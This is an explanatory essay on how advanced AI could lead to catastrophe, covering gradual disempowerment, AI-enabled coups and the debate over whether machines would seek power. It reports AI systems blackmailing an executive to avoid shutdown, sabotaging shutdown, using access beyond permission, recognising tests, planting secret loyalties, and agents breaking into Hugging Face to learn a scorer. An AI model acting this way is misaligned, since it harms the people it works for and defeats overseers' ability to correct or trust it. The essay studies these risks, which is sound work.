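Several researchers who think AI could end in catastrophe describe dangers that would be harder to stop than a single machine with an off switch within reach. Some expect people to gradually give up control to a great many systems, most of which do roughly what their owners ask. Others worry about a few people using obedient systems to gain power over everyone else.

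### Chapman's pools of power

David Chapman, a former AI researcher who now writes on philosophy, thinks the mind-like AI of fiction distracts from other risks. In his web-book *Better without AI* (2023), he complains that researchers have also left a gap. AI ethics researchers mostly study how companies and states use present systems to treat groups unfairly, while AI safety researchers mostly study extinction. He is interested in the disasters in between, which are worse than one that kills a few million people but short of human extinction.

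Chapman doubts that intelligence alone put humans above chimpanzees, and argues that we should fear power instead. He thinks AI is dangerous when it creates large pools of power that nobody keeps in check, and that it hardly matters who uses them. If an army put all its armed drones under one control program, an ambitious general could use them to overthrow the government, a hacker could steal the password, a faulty update could send them to the wrong city, or a conscious program might take them over. Splitting the drones among several separate commands would make all four disasters smaller, and an army could do that without first deciding whether programs can be conscious.

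A system without a mind can also do damage by influencing people. The programs that choose what people see on social media select whatever keeps them looking, and posts that make people angry often do. Such a program has no political aims, but it can harm a parliament without having access to anything inside it, because the users it angers vote and occasionally turn violent. In one of Chapman's scenarios, programs that generate content to hold people's attention stir up political movements until countries go to war. In another, ministers and managers follow AI advice that they can't explain, until people revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive.

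The war scenario goes well beyond the evidence. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that they had switched a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This is evidence against a quick effect on individuals, but weaker evidence against a slow effect on newspapers and parties, which had spent years adapting to the old feed.

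### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a religion needs believers to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than votes do, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

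AI could reduce the need for people without anyone planning it. A firm that has people check every decision will lose business to a firm that lets AI decide faster. An AI system works all night and its owner can copy it, whereas an accountant takes years to train, and employing one means paying payroll taxes and at least the minimum wage. Students may stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which would make employers more dependent on machines. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments.

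In culture, harmful ideas have needed living followers, and AI might remove that limit. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually died out with them. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make models from other companies behave like Sydney.

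A hypothetical country's tax base illustrates the argument. The country's workers own no shares, and the state taxes both wages and profits at 30%. AI then doubles output but does most of the work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 54 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |

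Tax revenue doubles, from 30 to 60, but the finance minister has less financial reason to spend it on people. A school programme that costs 1 and raises wages by a tenth used to bring in 1.8 in extra tax. Now it brings in 0.6, which is less than it costs. A subsidy for data centres that costs 1 and raises profits by a tenth used to bring in 1.2 and now brings in 5.4.

The state could easily keep the workers from getting poorer. They used to take home 42 after tax and now take home 14. The state could pay them the missing 28 and still have 32 left, more than its whole budget before. But two-thirds of the workers' income would then be a payment that the government could cut. A general strike would once have stopped the factories and emptied the treasury, but now it would cost the state about a tenth of its revenue.

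So redistribution solves the money problem by making people more dependent on the state, just as the state becomes less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue. A government that can pay its army and supporters with oil money has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found its large oil reserves, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. This suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong.

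Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count only because workers, officials and soldiers would stop cooperating with a government that ignored an election. If that is right, the vote will also lose its force, though perhaps last. The tax example can't settle this, since it shows only that a government would have less reason to care about its people, not what the government would do.

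### Catastrophe without a ringleader

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had told a similar story several years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. An automated police department that had to reduce complaints would start by catching burglars. Later it might find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints worked better. People would notice and correct the target, but as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would also have a measurable target.

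In the second half of Christiano's story, some systems seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because useful systems get more responsibility. He admits that he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. If they became common, they would cooperate until people could no longer recover from many systems failing at once, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. Or generals might give an order and find that it isn't carried out.

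Because most of this is gradual, some readers took it to be a peaceful story in which humans become irrelevant. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that any army worth having would be robotic by then, so the systems could take what they wanted by force. Christiano later compared such systems to employees. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI systems, they can't reverse the decision, because almost everyone doing anything in the world is then an AI system that doesn't want them to.

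In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021), a mathematician who works on AI safety, describes a catastrophe that no single system or person causes. In his scenario, software that helps managers run companies works so well that companies let it replace the managers, and companies that refuse fall behind. Automated mining, building and electricity companies increasingly trade with each other, because dealing with people slows them down. They retire their workers on generous terms and sell people cheap goods, so a regulator who looks for harm to consumers finds none. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and the companies do not.

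Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers do and once with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way both times. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Competition between companies could work like that, so fixing or closing one company wouldn't help much. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch put the chance that humanity would die out through some such gradual handover at 50%. The production story doesn't support that figure, because it describes how people could die out but gives no reason to think it likely.

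Eric Drexler also describes many systems instead of a single machine, but he finds this much more reassuring. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents superintelligence as a collection of services, in which one translates, another designs drugs, and others develop new services as needed. Together they could eventually do any intellectual task better than people. AI research would also speed up as services did more of it, without any one machine rewriting itself. A translation service could be better than every human translator without having any reason to acquire resources such as power stations.

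Drexler sees dangers in such a world, including criminals, addictive products and people who use the services to build dangerous agents. But he denies that competition would force people to give up the important decisions. A missile or a trading program has to react too fast for a human to approve each move, whereas a government deciding whether to go to war has time to consider AI advice. Critch's companies have to negotiate contracts at machine speed, so part of the disagreement is about how many important decisions have to be made too fast for human approval.

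Drexler also expected general-purpose agents to offer little that a set of services couldn't. In 2023 he wrote that language models had made such agents easier to build than he had thought, and that companies would probably build them even though they were less valuable than people supposed. Companies now sell these agents, so his work serves better as an account of what engineers could choose to build than as a forecast.

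These accounts keep different parts of the public story:

| | Must the machine be someone? | Must it be smarter than any human? | Must it want things at our expense? | Where does its power come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | No | No | No, people may supply the aims | Whatever people connect it to |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No single system, but AI must do most work better or more cheaply | No, institutions can drift while each system does its job | Jobs that people used to do |
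| Christiano | No | The systems together must be | Only in the second half of the story | Useful work at first, then automated police and armies |
| Critch | No | The network must outpace people | No, competition is enough | Factories, energy and supplies |
| Drexler | No | The services together would be | No, though someone could build an agent that does | Services that people direct |

### People who use AI to take power

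*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats harmful use by people as a separate route to disaster, since it can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. AI can supply skills that used to require a team. A person who wanted to kill many people might once have needed to recruit a biologist, who might have talked him out of it or called the police.

Coups usually need many helpers, too. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite KGB troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such people, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

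- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company builds a secret loyalty into its systems. Military robots pass every safety test, enter service and later take part in a coup on his behalf.
- A few people keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody can resist them.

In all three cases the person supplies the self and the ambition, so the machine needs neither. The machine does have to be very capable, and no army could yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. The third case also depends on rivals not having AI of similar quality. But the first two don't require superintelligence, only enough dependable robots and software that can do officials' jobs.

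Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, and that outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties. They also want AI companies to share their strongest systems with more people, which is hard to do while keeping those systems away from terrorists. Chapman's view has the same difficulty. A government can prevent strangers from misusing dangerous AI by restricting access to it, but this gives a lot of power to whoever controls that access.

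The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, sorts AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy, including people's growing reliance on AI for thinking and company. The fear of a rebellious machine would come under loss of control, which is one of the two kinds of malfunction, while a coup would presumably count as malicious use.

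Gradual disempowerment fits the scheme badly, because it would begin as a labour-market effect and end as a loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it separately as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems and builds up unevenly. The paper concludes that people would have to manage much of the risk outside the AI company, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still afford to live. Testing one model before its release can't reveal this problem, because the model itself may have no fault.

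### Owners and voters with aligned AI

Christiano objected to Critch that if engineers learn to make AI that does what its owner wants, the shareholders in Critch's story could tell their companies to stop using up the oxygen. He argued that an aligned company would automate, trade and grow as fast as any other, and then do what its shareholders wanted with the proceeds. If food ran short, its AI would put as much effort into securing food as it had put into building factories. If the whole economy was heading for disaster, the AI chief executive could warn the board.

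Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to stop consulting it, because every meeting slows the company down and its competitors have given up meetings. Each board might wish the others would slow down, but they have no agreement to do so, and competition law could prevent one. He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. If a system makes the right decision 99.99% of the time, the chance that it makes a million right decisions in a row is practically zero.

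That calculation proves less than it seems to, because most wrong decisions are small and people can correct them. Critch's point about the boards is better. Each board can have an AI that does what it asks, and they can still end up with a result none of them wanted, as fishing fleets do when they empty a sea. But fishing countries sometimes agree on quotas, and aligned AI could help companies and governments draft such agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Christiano also thinks that looking after humans would cost an advanced economy very little. Critch agrees about the long run, but he fears that early in the race, companies that cared only about gaining power would quickly outcompete the others. So aligned AI would make the problem much easier, but solving it would also depend on politics.

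Owning shares might not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to factory owners. The aristocrats didn't starve, though, and many of their descendants are still rich. The example is more worrying for people who own nothing, because they would depend on the goodwill of shareholders or on the state.

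Voters may oppose these developments. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for showing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include every feedback that makes matters worse but leave out those that would slow the decline, such as protest movements and changes in public opinion. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

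Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think competition would wear it down. A country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't, and the most powerful economies would then belong to the states whose people had the least say. That is a real obstacle, although countries have sometimes limited a technology despite rivalry, as they did with atmospheric nuclear tests. Jedlička instead thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI exists.

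### Whether lost influence is a catastrophe

In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people are richer than ever but have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, while the cultures have little influence on the states around them. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford food even though the economy is booming.

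The harsher version is plainly a catastrophe, but the milder one is harder to judge. Most people who have ever lived had almost no influence on their rulers or their economy, and few of us influence ours much. A medieval peasant would have immediately accepted a life with good health care, plenty of food and no say in government. But peasants could hope that their grandchildren would get more say, partly because lords needed peasants.

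Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as existential, even if people remain prosperous, but only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to undo it. This seems the right test, because the main danger in being powerless is that nobody can correct what goes wrong later. Prosperous people who could still replace their AI systems would only have delegated work to them. If they couldn't replace them, their comfort would depend on every later decision by systems or rulers that no longer needed them. Some would call that a catastrophe as soon as it became irreversible, and others only if the payments people lived on stopped. Both can agree that it isn't extinction. Predicting extinction requires the further claim that people would lose the food, water and land they live on.

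### Signs in current data

If the theory is right, the share of income that goes to workers should eventually fall towards zero. In the figures that Kulveit and colleagues use, workers' share of US output has stayed around 60% for more than a century. Official figures for American businesses alone show a decline since about 2000, but it began long before language models, and economists have proposed many other causes. The US tax base has hardly begun to shift as the invented country's did. In the 2024 fiscal year, income and payroll taxes on individuals brought in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate tax about a tenth. Some of the income tax was on investment income, but most of the money still came from people's work.

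These figures are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining workers more productive, and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Both they and people who regard AI as a normal technology would therefore expect a healthy labour market now. But the theory is hard to test if the labour market stays healthy until it is almost too late, so its supporters need to name earlier signs.

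They suggest several measures, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular writing and music that people still create. These would be better signs than wages because they measure who decides, and a company can hand over decisions while its staff are still well paid. A rise in AI decisions wouldn't by itself show that people had lost control, since a manager who can overrule the software and sometimes does is still in charge. It would be more worrying if companies stopped overruling it because the delay would harm their business too much.

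## Whether a machine without human drives would seek power

The argument about losing control assumes that a machine would resist being switched off, and several well-known sceptics see no reason it would. Evolution gave animals the will to survive and to get their way, but it did not shape computers, so the sceptics expect a machine to do its work and stop when told to.

### Where the wish to dominate comes from

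The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He found it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and with no desire to rule anyone.

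Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them", as Russell quotes him. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights over rank but don't make it want to fight.

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, thinks that people who fear an evil superintelligence assume it would be greedy, competitive and vengeful. He says no programmer would bother to include these traits, even if it could be done. He also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI without feelings couldn't want anything.

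Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answers Shermer with the example of a bulldozer, which will wreck a street without feeling anything if someone wedges its throttle open with a shoe. A heat-seeking missile doesn't need emotions to hit its target either. These examples refute Chorost's claim, but they don't answer Pinker, who denied only that a machine pursuing a goal people have given it would also pick up the goal of ruling us.

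### What Pinker and Bostrom agree on

Bostrom shares Pinker's premise that being smart is different from wanting something. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called it the orthogonality thesis. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car. Making the car a much better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Intelligence alone won't make a machine want to rule us or care about us. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates this idea to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive a passion from reason alone. A machine that calculates digits of π would not have to conclude that this was a waste of time and turn to art or human happiness.

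The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell agrees that it might, but says that understanding wouldn't prevent the harm. A burglar knows that his victims will mind and steals anyway. Similarly, a machine could know that people minded what it was doing and have a goal that gave this no weight.

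David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that language models make this less likely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused, giving moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of what the model would do if it controlled a laboratory, but it suggests that developers no longer have to write out human values by hand, as the older examples assumed.

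The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers will produce. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mentions the natural worry that a machine trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems are like. The causal claim that matters most here is instrumental convergence.

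### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would develop some of the same "drives". Bostrom lists five: surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources. A machine could pursue these without valuing any of them for its own sake. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to stopping for fuel, which almost every driver has to do whatever the destination. Russell's best-known version of the argument is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

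Russell and LeCun argued about this robot on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a simulated world in which the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though nobody has programmed in hatred or a survival instinct. LeCun replied that the robot would lose its interest in surviving once it had delivered the coffee. He added that engineers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

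Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button to disable the person. A penalty of 0.02 for disabling a person would be enough to stop it. But if the chance of being switched off is 50%, pressing the button gains 0.5, so the robot will press it despite the penalty. LeCun is right that a safeguard can work, but only if it outweighs what the machine stands to lose. He has also in effect granted that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any emotion.

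The means on Bostrom's list are sometimes useless. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that an agent might benefit from changing its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

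### One way to stop and three ways to go on

People can imagine robots that protect themselves and robots that don't, so imagined examples can't show what most goals would lead a machine to do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a proof that would cover most goals at once. They represent the world as a set of states with moves between them, and a goal as a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

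In a simple example, a robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it shuts down permanently. If it turns right, it enters a corridor leading to three rooms, where it must pick one and stay for ever. The robot maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the final state counts. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot does best by shutting down in one case out of four and by turning right in the other three.

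The robot in this calculation usually turns right because there are more places to go on that side, not because it fears being shut down. With 99 rooms there, it would turn right 99 times in 100. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a convergent goal in a similar way, by what an agent with randomly generated goals would be likely to choose. Turner and colleagues' larger example is the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost ends the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of ways to go on.

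The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, and prove that shutdown can't win the vote in such a situation, whatever the rewards are.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it as the best reward an agent can get from its current position, averaged over many goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shut-down robot scores 1/2, because it has no choice. The robot in the corridor can take the best of three rooms and scores 3/4.

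More power in this sense isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe a map on which one path gives more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best path only one time in three, because it is a detour for most goals. The result also depends on how patient the robot is. If our robot cared only about the next moment, it would compare being shut down with standing in the corridor, and each would be better half the time.

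### Goals out of a hat

Companies don't choose a machine's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that trained systems rarely act optimally. They also cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power.

Turner later became much more critical of such theorems and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving them. He thinks researchers misunderstood what reward does in training. Reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, but the trained system needn't have reward as its goal, just as a dog trained with biscuits may still sit when nobody has one.

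His essay *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* left out systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. When a reader asked about very long training on tasks with checkable results, he replied that this could be a very bad idea and added, "You train for agency, you might well get agency." Companies now train their leading models on many such tasks, so the case the essay left out has become common. Another reader thought the imperfections of training were little comfort, just as nobody should expect errors in the equations to get a rocket to the Moon when the equations show it will miss.

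Thorstad's main complaint is that people move too quickly between three claims:

- Power would be useful to agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would try to get power.
- Many agents would try to get so much power that humanity permanently lost its own.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people who would like a pay rise don't want to run the world. The fear of a takeover depends on the last claim on the list, but a proof that power is useful supports only the first. To go beyond the first claim, someone has to show that a machine's other values would count for very little, as the coffee robot's penalty did when the stakes rose.

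He also objects to counting final states. Suppose engineers replace the robot's single shutdown state with a place called Dreamland, which it can never leave and where it can do ten harmless things, such as counting different flocks of sheep. There are now ten final states on the left and three on the right, so a goal drawn at random favours Dreamland ten times in 13. If counting states predicts how real machines will behave, engineers can make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that is absurd, because a sensible machine's goal would not distinguish between flocks, then counting states is a poor guide to how machines will behave.

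A defender of the theorem can answer that the rooms stand for differences that people build machines to respond to, such as whether the coffee arrives, and that the flocks of sheep don't. That seems right, but the argument then requires us to know something about the machine's goals. The remaining claim is that most useful tasks require the machine to be running, which is plausible without a theorem.

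Thorstad also doubts that a machine would be harmless only by luck. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of reassigning the values he places on these options would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing pushed him towards some values and away from others. Training can do the same for a machine, but the theorem doesn't cover how well it does so.

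Gallow, unlike Thorstad, accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. Among three or more, she leans somewhat towards acts whose results are more certain. In one of his illustrations, the chances that she prefers each act are 38%, 33% and 29%. When she has several choices to make in a row, she also tends to protect her present desires and keep more choices open. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, gathering resources or self-improvement.

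Gallow's result differs from Turner's partly because of what the agents can care about. Sia may have preferences about how she gets somewhere as well as where she ends up, so she might dislike interrupting her calculation of π to take over the Earth. A fair reply to Gallow is that looking at a single choice leaves out the benefits of an instrumental goal, which come later. His results for sequences of choices are closer to Turner's, since staying switched on often keeps choices open. He accepts that the two can overlap, but thinks this supports Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

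Philosophers disagree even about the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes another evolutionary argument against the takeover story. In that story, the machine usually has one overriding goal and treats everything else as a means to it. But people and other animals have many values, and no single one decides everything. This can't tell us what engineers will build, but it shows that an intelligent agent doesn't need a single goal. Researchers can test whether today's AI systems sacrifice everything else to the task in front of them.

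### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic published the best-known tests of this kind in June 2025 under the title *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers had models handle email at an invented company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

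The researchers also tested versions in which the company's new plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and others in which the company only planned to replace the model. Either the conflict or the threat of replacement could be enough to lead a model to blackmail. With neither, the models almost never did it, so they weren't simply blackmailing anyone whose secret they came across.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's summary, which covers 16 models from several companies. All of the behaviour occurred in simulations, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and compares the model to a trusted colleague who turns against the company. That comparison again treats the model as an artificial person, but the percentages would be the same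 without it.

Critics called the scenario contrived because the model had only a few emails to read, and these contained a secret, a threat and a deadline. Anthropic conceded that putting these so close together may have made blackmail look like the obvious move, and that it had left the models few other ways to reach their goal. In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it to the attempts to teach language to apes in the 1970s, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and saw human traits in the apes.

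The models sometimes noticed that the scenario was artificial. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that a more convincing scenario would have produced more blackmail, which counts against the critics. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have affected whether it blackmailed the executive.

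Companies publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported that the model behaved much better in tests like these but recognised many of them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that went with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A good score may therefore mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned what a test looks like.

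The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported that the model was at times too eager to finish computer tasks and used access that nobody had given it permission to use. It did this to get past obstacles in routine work, with no affair to expose and no threat of being shut down.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real attack that began during a test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a short independent investigation that August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

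This is a good example of instrumental convergence on a small scale. An agent pursuing a high score on almost any test can benefit from knowing how the scorer works. Nobody at OpenAI had to build in a wish to break into other companies. LeCun could correctly reply that OpenAI did build in the pursuit of high scores, on a test of hacking, and left out a strong enough safeguard. But he had thought only very stupid engineers would make that mistake.

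The incident supports the second claim on Thorstad's list, that agents will try to get power that helps them, if access to another company's systems counts as power. It doesn't support the third, because the agents were seeking information about a scorer, which is far from disempowering humanity. If the underlying models had a fixed urge to gain power, we might expect nearly all of the agents to take part, but about 500 didn't. Some of those may never have had the chance, so their absence is only weak evidence that circumstances mattered.

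### A drive, an imitation or a task

These results have at least three possible explanations. The systems may have something like a drive to survive or gain power, which would appear in any task. They may be imitating human writing, which includes many blackmailers and many computers, such as HAL, that refuse to be switched off. Or they may be pursuing the task so single-mindedly that they treat people and rules as obstacles. Each explanation predicts different results when researchers change the test.

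| Change to the test | A drive to survive | Imitation of stories | Pursuit of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good successor will finish the task | Resists shutdown anyway | Depends on whether it still reads like a story | Stops resisting |
| The same threat, in dull material with no familiar plot | Resists anyway | Mostly stops | Resists if shutdown would leave the task unfinished |
| Clear instructions that obeying a shutdown comes before the task | Resists anyway | Depends on the story | Stops resisting |

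In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tried, including o3. This is what one would expect if the models had resisted in order to finish the task. But Palisade later found that some models still interfered under explicit instructions, so the question remains open.

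The blackmail results are more mixed. Some models resorted to blackmail when the company planned only to replace them, which looks more like a drive than the mathematics results do. But these models may have been trying to finish their work, or continuing a story, since the emails read like a plot that leads to blackmail. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to place the same facts among thousands of routine emails and tell the model that its successor would do the job just as well. They could also train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes stories about rebellious machines, and give both the same test.

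Pursuit of the task seems to best explain the agents' behavior at Hugging Face. An agent with a drive to survive would have had more use for a safe place to keep running than for details of how its work would be graded. Imitation may still have shaped how the agents wrote to each other, and perhaps how many of them joined in.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If a model is imitating stories, developers can change its training data. If it is too intent on its task, they can give clearer instructions and make rewards depend on how the model succeeds as well as whether it does. A drive would be harder to deal with, because it would survive both remedies. Training could produce a drive without evolution and without anyone programming it in. An agent that is switched off halfway through a task earns no reward for it, so training on many long tasks could favour a general habit of staying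 switched on, which might persist when there was no task left to finish.

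## How much power greater intelligence gives

A machine that resists shutdown is a threat only if its resistance works. People who expect it to work often compare humans with chimpanzees. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, told Clearer Thinking that intelligence made humans powerful, since humans go to the Moon and chimps don't. On this view, a machine smarter than us would have powers we can't imagine, just as chimpanzees can't imagine a rocket.

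### What humans have that chimpanzees lack

David Chapman thinks the comparison is historically wrong. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture, and the enormous gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from better brains. He also complains that people who predict superhuman powers rarely say which powers they mean or how a machine would get them.

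Chapman is right that intelligence alone doesn't determine how much power a species has, since people with much the same brains have both hunted with spears and split the atom. But "no more powerful" overstates the case. People crossed the sea to Australia tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and many researchers think hunters helped wipe out the continent's largest animals.

The usual reply is that the ability to build up culture is itself a mental difference. Human brains are about three times as heavy as chimpanzee brains, and humans have language and deliberately teach each other. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, and some crack nuts with stones, but they have not moved beyond stones despite having had as long as humans to improve the method. A mental advantage may therefore bring little power at first but a great deal once knowledge has accumulated.

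A language model learns from a large part of what people have written about chemistry, law and programming, so it starts with knowledge that took humans thousands of years to accumulate. This makes Chapman's history less comforting than it first appears, because AI systems don't have to repeat that slow process. But much of what people know isn't in any book, and human power also consists of mines, ports and factories, which a model doesn't acquire by reading.

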